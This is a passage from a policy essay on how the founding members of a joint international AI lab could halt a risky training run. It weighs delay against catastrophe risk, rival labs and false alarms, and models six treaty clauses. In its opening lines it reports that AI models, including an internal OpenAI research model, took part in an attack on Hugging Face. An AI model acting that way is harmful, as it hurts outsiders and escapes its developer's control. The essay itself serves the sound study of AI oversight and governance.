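The other eight could not remove the risk by promising to keep the model inside the lab. Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the main one was a research model that the company used only internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

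Halting the run would not remove all the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger from a model of a given ability existing from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause suspends the second danger, but the first continues every month. In the scenario, someone could still steal the unfinished model, and the lab's earlier models would still be in use.

### What the other eight need from it

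How long the founder can hold up the run depends on what it controls.

A founder with no data centres can withdraw its staff and stop paying. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that members of a joint project could withhold investment to express concerns about safety. That would be effective if the project still needed the money. It would probably not delay this project with six months of a run left and eight other governments able to cover the shortfall.

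A founder that hosts half the computing power is in a much stronger position. The sites are on its territory, so it can send in the police or cut off the electricity regardless of the lab's rules. If the other eight have a copy of the unfinished model and can continue at half speed, six months of work would take them twelve.

They could shorten the delay by building new sites. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. If the eight replaced the lost half in four months, they would have done two months' work by then and would need another four months at full speed, so the run would end two months late. If the replacement took twelve months, it would come too late to help, and the run would end six months late.

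The host's position would also weaken over time. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, the sites the eight still controlled would match the lab's original capacity within half a year.

A founder that supplies chips, or the machines that make them, can apply pressure more slowly. It cannot take back chips already in the data centres, so the run would finish on time unless the chips needed regular permission to keep working. But the supplier could delay the next, larger run and prevent the eight from replacing lost sites, which would make it a valuable ally for the host. Sastry and colleagues note that a few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the most advanced chip-printing machines. They also warn that cutting off a buyer gives it a reason to develop its own supply chain.

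A founder that holds one of the nine key shares to the model has almost no power alone, because unlocking the model takes only six shares and the other holders have eight. Even with three allies, it could only keep a stored model locked and could not stop a run in progress.

Only the host of half the computing power could delay this run on its own. In Forethought's design, that host is the United States, which also has a majority of the votes. The smaller founders would have a greater need for a binding right to halt, because they could not physically enforce a halt themselves.

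### What a delay is worth

Suppose the run has a 2% chance of ending in disaster, and each month of safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. If the eight finish the run on schedule, the risk is 2%. A four-month delay lowers it to about 1.6%, and a twelve-month delay to about 1.1%. The host in the example could delay the run by two to six months, which would lower the risk to between 1.8% and 1.5%.

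Each month of delay removes a little less risk than the one before. The first removes 0.1 percentage points, and the twelfth removes less than 0.06.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan uses a rate of 8.3% a month, which would leave a risk of 1.4% after four months and 0.7% after twelve. But that rate is only as reliable as a forecasting group's judgement that careful regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan's assumption that the regulation amounted to a one-year pause.

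Safety work may also progress unevenly. At the assumed rate, a two-week pause like OpenAI's would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.95%. But OpenAI used its pause to secure the systems in which it trains models and to extend its monitoring. Specific repairs like these could remove much more risk than an average two weeks of research.

The result depends heavily on how the lab uses the computers left idle by the halt. In Gan's model, safety research slows to half its usual pace if the lab uses all its computing power to serve customers, and runs at just over twice that pace if the power freed from capability research goes to safety. Applying these figures to the scenario gives a risk after four months of 1.8% if the computers serve customers and 1.3% if the freed power goes to safety. A founder that can halt the research but can't influence how the computers are used may therefore gain little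 from the halt.

#### The cost of waiting

The eight could argue that any delay would lead to more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the risk of disaster with the number of people who die while waiting for AI that could cure disease and ageing. The paper assumes people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it. An average of 40 years implies about 2.5% of people die each year, or 0.2% each month. In the scenario, the first month of delay lowers the risk of disaster by only half that monthly figure, so on these assumptions the eight should not wait at all. Bostrom likewise finds that when the initial risk is low, a delay is worthwhile only if safety work progresses exceptionally fast.

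This argument depends on the run itself producing the cures. If the run is one of several steps towards them, a short halt may not delay the cures by the same amount. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work, which makes a disaster that ends humanity look less bad than it would if they were counted.

The same paper also offers some support for the halting founder. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after a lab has a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy at that point is a pause of months or a few years. If the halted run has already produced such a system, four months could remove much more than the assumed fifth of the risk.

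#### A rival outside the lab

A competitor outside the lab could make a long halt dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods. Finke uses a lead of about seven months. A four-month halt would leave the lab ahead on all but the lowest of these figures, but a twelve-month halt would use up the whole lead. A lab that combined the resources of nine countries might start further ahead.

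Suppose the rival would hold back if the lab finished first, and that its own run carries a 2% risk because it does no extra safety work. If a twelve-month halt lets the rival catch up and train its model, the combined risk is about 3.1%, compared with 2% if the lab finishes its run on schedule.

If the rival would train its model anyway, its 2% risk counts whether or not the lab halts, and the halt still helps. The effect on total risk therefore depends on how likely the halt is to cause a rival run that would not otherwise happen. A twelve-month halt lowers the total risk if that likelihood is below about 46%. For a four-month halt, the limit is about 19%, but a rival also has much less time to catch up.

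### Mistaken halts and hostage-taking

The founder may also be wrong about the danger. Suppose each of the nine members has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm during a harmless run and a 30% chance of noticing the danger in a risky one. The table shows how often the lab would halt under different rules. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 runs, of which 100 are risky.

| Members needed to halt | Chance of halting a harmless run | Chance of halting a risky run | Risky runs halted (of 100) | Harmless runs halted (of 900) |
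|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 96% | 96 | 333 |
| Two | 7% | 80% | 80 | 64 |
| Three | 0.8% | 54% | 54 | 8 |
| Four | 0.06% | 27% | 27 | 1 |

If any one member can stop a run, the lab will catch nearly all the risky runs, but more than three quarters of its halts will be mistakes. Requiring two members to agree removes four fifths of those mistaken halts and still catches 80% of the risky runs. If four members must agree, almost every halt will be justified, but nearly three quarters of the risky runs will go ahead.

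These figures assume that the members reach their judgements independently. In practice, they would read many of the same test results and listen to the same experts, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. If all nine always agreed, the lab would halt 5% of harmless runs and 30% of risky ones, however many members the rule required. The more closely their judgements match, the less the choice of rule matters. Members could make their judgements more independent by employing their own evaluators.

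The table also leaves out members who raise an alarm they do not believe in. A government might halt a run to get a larger share of the profits or a concession on trade, as Hungary held up the loan to Ukraine over oil. Requiring a second member to agree would make this harder, because two governments seldom have the same unrelated grievance at the same time. Two governments could still do this together, since Slovakia also wanted the Russian oil.

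Sastry and colleagues consider chips that would start a large training run only if every party had approved it, and compare them to the locks that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon. Such a system would stop a single party from taking a risk on everyone's behalf. But it would also give enormous power to each party with a veto, and they note that vetoes elsewhere have blocked the goals they were meant to serve.

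### Six clauses that could protect a halt

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits on its pace, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A joint lab could set such limits in its founding treaty, before any member knows who will want to halt which run. The table shows how long each of six possible clauses would make the eight wait in the scenario, and how much risk would remain if safety work continued at the assumed rate.

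| Clause | Wait before the eight can continue | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No use of joint assets during a halt | 4 to 12 months or more, to build new sites | 1.6% to 1.1% |
| Halt lapses after 60 days unless others extend it | 2 months | 1.8% |
| Independent review, with a risk limit of 1% | 14 months | Just under 1% |
| Ban on training outside the lab | As long as the halt lasts | Depends on the halt |
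| Four months' notice before continuing | 4 months | 1.6% |
| Seat and right of return for the halting member | None | 2% |

#### No use of joint assets

Under the first clause, the eight remaining members could continue only with their own computers, money and staff. If the clause also covered the unfinished model, they would have to start the training run over. The clause would give a small founder roughly the same protection that the host of half the computing power already has.

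The main objection to letting one member halt the whole lab is that any member could use the threat of a halt to extort concessions from the others. A government that had paid 2% of the costs could stop all work for as long as it liked, and with nine members the lab would often stop for no good reason.

A complete freeze would also deny safety researchers the computers they need, so the risk would fall more slowly during the freeze. The founders could limit the clause to capability research, but the AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling capability research from safety research. It suggests requiring developers to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that they gain no private advantage from disguising capability research as safety. In a joint lab, publishing this work might also help the rival.

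#### A halt that lapses or goes to a vote

A time limit reduces the harm from mistaken and insincere halts. If one member can stop a run for two months, false alarms delay each harmless run by about three weeks on average, compared with more than four months if the member can stop it for a year. The treaty could let a halt continue beyond the limit if one or more other members agreed.

But the eight can wait for the limit to pass, as the United States could in some Intelsat votes. The halt would end on the same day whether or not anyone had dealt with the danger. The eight could also use the two months to prepare a faster run. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international pause could lead to very rapid progress once the pause ends.

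The treaty could reverse the default, so that a halt continued until the lab had shown that the alarm was false. OpenAI uses a similar rule on a much shorter timescale. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That works for a specific event that engineers can investigate, but a government's worry about what a model might do after another six months of training would be much harder to disprove.

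#### Independent safety review

Reviewers could decide when the run resumes, which would tie the length of the halt to evidence. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk, and that the government cap the weighted average. Its example is a limit of 1% a month for each company. Under a 1% limit, the eight in the scenario would have to wait fourteen months to resume the run, longer than the rival needs to catch up. Under a 1.5% limit, they would have to wait only six months.

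Nobody can currently measure risk finely enough to distinguish a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance. Bostrom models safety tests that a system with a 2% chance of catastrophe passes 98% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't make this finer distinction. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an existing outside assessment gives no numerical risk estimate. It also acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and eight governments could press them harder than companies could.

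Reviewers who cannot measure the risk might settle for checking that the eight had considered it carefully, much as EU judges did with the Council in the patent case. In Bostrom's model, a policy that responds to test results does better than any fixed delay, because it lets safe systems go ahead early and holds back those that keep failing. The review would be more useful if the treaty listed specific tests the AI system had to pass, instead of asking for a single figure.

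#### A ban on training outside the lab

Unless members are banned from continuing the work elsewhere, those that dislike a halt can take their own chips and do so. Forethought includes such a ban in its design, partly because it values the ability to pause for a few months at a time. The ban would make no difference to a two-month halt, but it would keep a longer one from becoming meaningless.

An agreement to halt would not bind the rival, and a member might break it if the rival came close. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two powers to show when an agreement to limit AI holds. Each power gets 1 from keeping the agreement and 1.5 from winning a race, while a loser gets nothing. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both, a power gains by breaking the agreement only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning.

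With the scenario's 2% risk of disaster, the threshold falls to 68%. If a long halt also reduced the value of staying in the lab from 1 to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 61%. The ban is therefore least reliable when the halt is long and a member thinks it could win on its own. The model probably understates how attractive breaking the agreement would be, because it assigns losing to another country the same value as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie point out this weakness themselves.

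#### Notice periods

The treaty could let the eight continue without the founder, or leave the lab and train elsewhere, after a fixed notice period. Finke recommends four months' notice for members that want to leave an international agreement limiting AI, because a country outside the agreement might be able to build a frontier data centre in about that time and members should be free to respond by then. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

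The 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear weapons required six months' notice to withdraw, and its 2010 successor required three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, after which the treaty ended for every country, even if only one had given notice. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than those in nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

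The objection is that the eight could spend the four months building new sites and resume as soon as they were free to. A longer notice period would leave more time for safety work, but the eight would be more tempted to ignore the notice. Giving notice also does not ensure that the other members will accept a departure. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice expired, and withdrew again in 2003. Many of the other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

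#### A seat and a right of return

The last clause would let the halting founder see the test results, rejoin later on its old terms and attend meetings. Ministers from states outside an enhanced cooperation can already attend its meetings. A founder that still bears the risk of the run has more use for such access than Sweden had, because it could warn the others if later tests looked worse and prepare its own defences if they ignored the warning.

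But this clause does not reduce the risk, which stays at 2% if the eight continue without pausing. It could also make leaving too easy. A member could stop paying, let the others take the blame for any accident, and return once the model was making money. The treaty could require it to pay its missed contributions before returning. The eight might also hesitate to share secrets with a government that had left. Sastry and colleagues note that anyone voting on a training run needs details of it that may be commercially or personally sensitive.

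#### Combining the clauses

A two-stage halt would avoid much of the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. For example, any one member could stop a run for two months, and the halt would last a full year if a second member agreed. During either stage, the lab's computers would be available only for safety work.

With the error rates assumed earlier, a run that starts with a 2% risk would end with an average risk of 1.2%, and false alarms would delay a harmless run by an average of 1.5 months. If any one member could impose the full one-year halt, the average risk would be slightly lower, at 1.1%, but the average delay to a harmless run would rise to 4.4 months. If a one-year halt needed four members, false alarms would cause almost no delay, but the average risk would be nearly 1.8%.

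These averages assume independent judgements and a rival that does not catch up within the year. If the rival were closer, the second stage would have to be shorter. In the scenario, the founder could halt the run for two months on its own, but would have to persuade one of the other eight to extend the halt.
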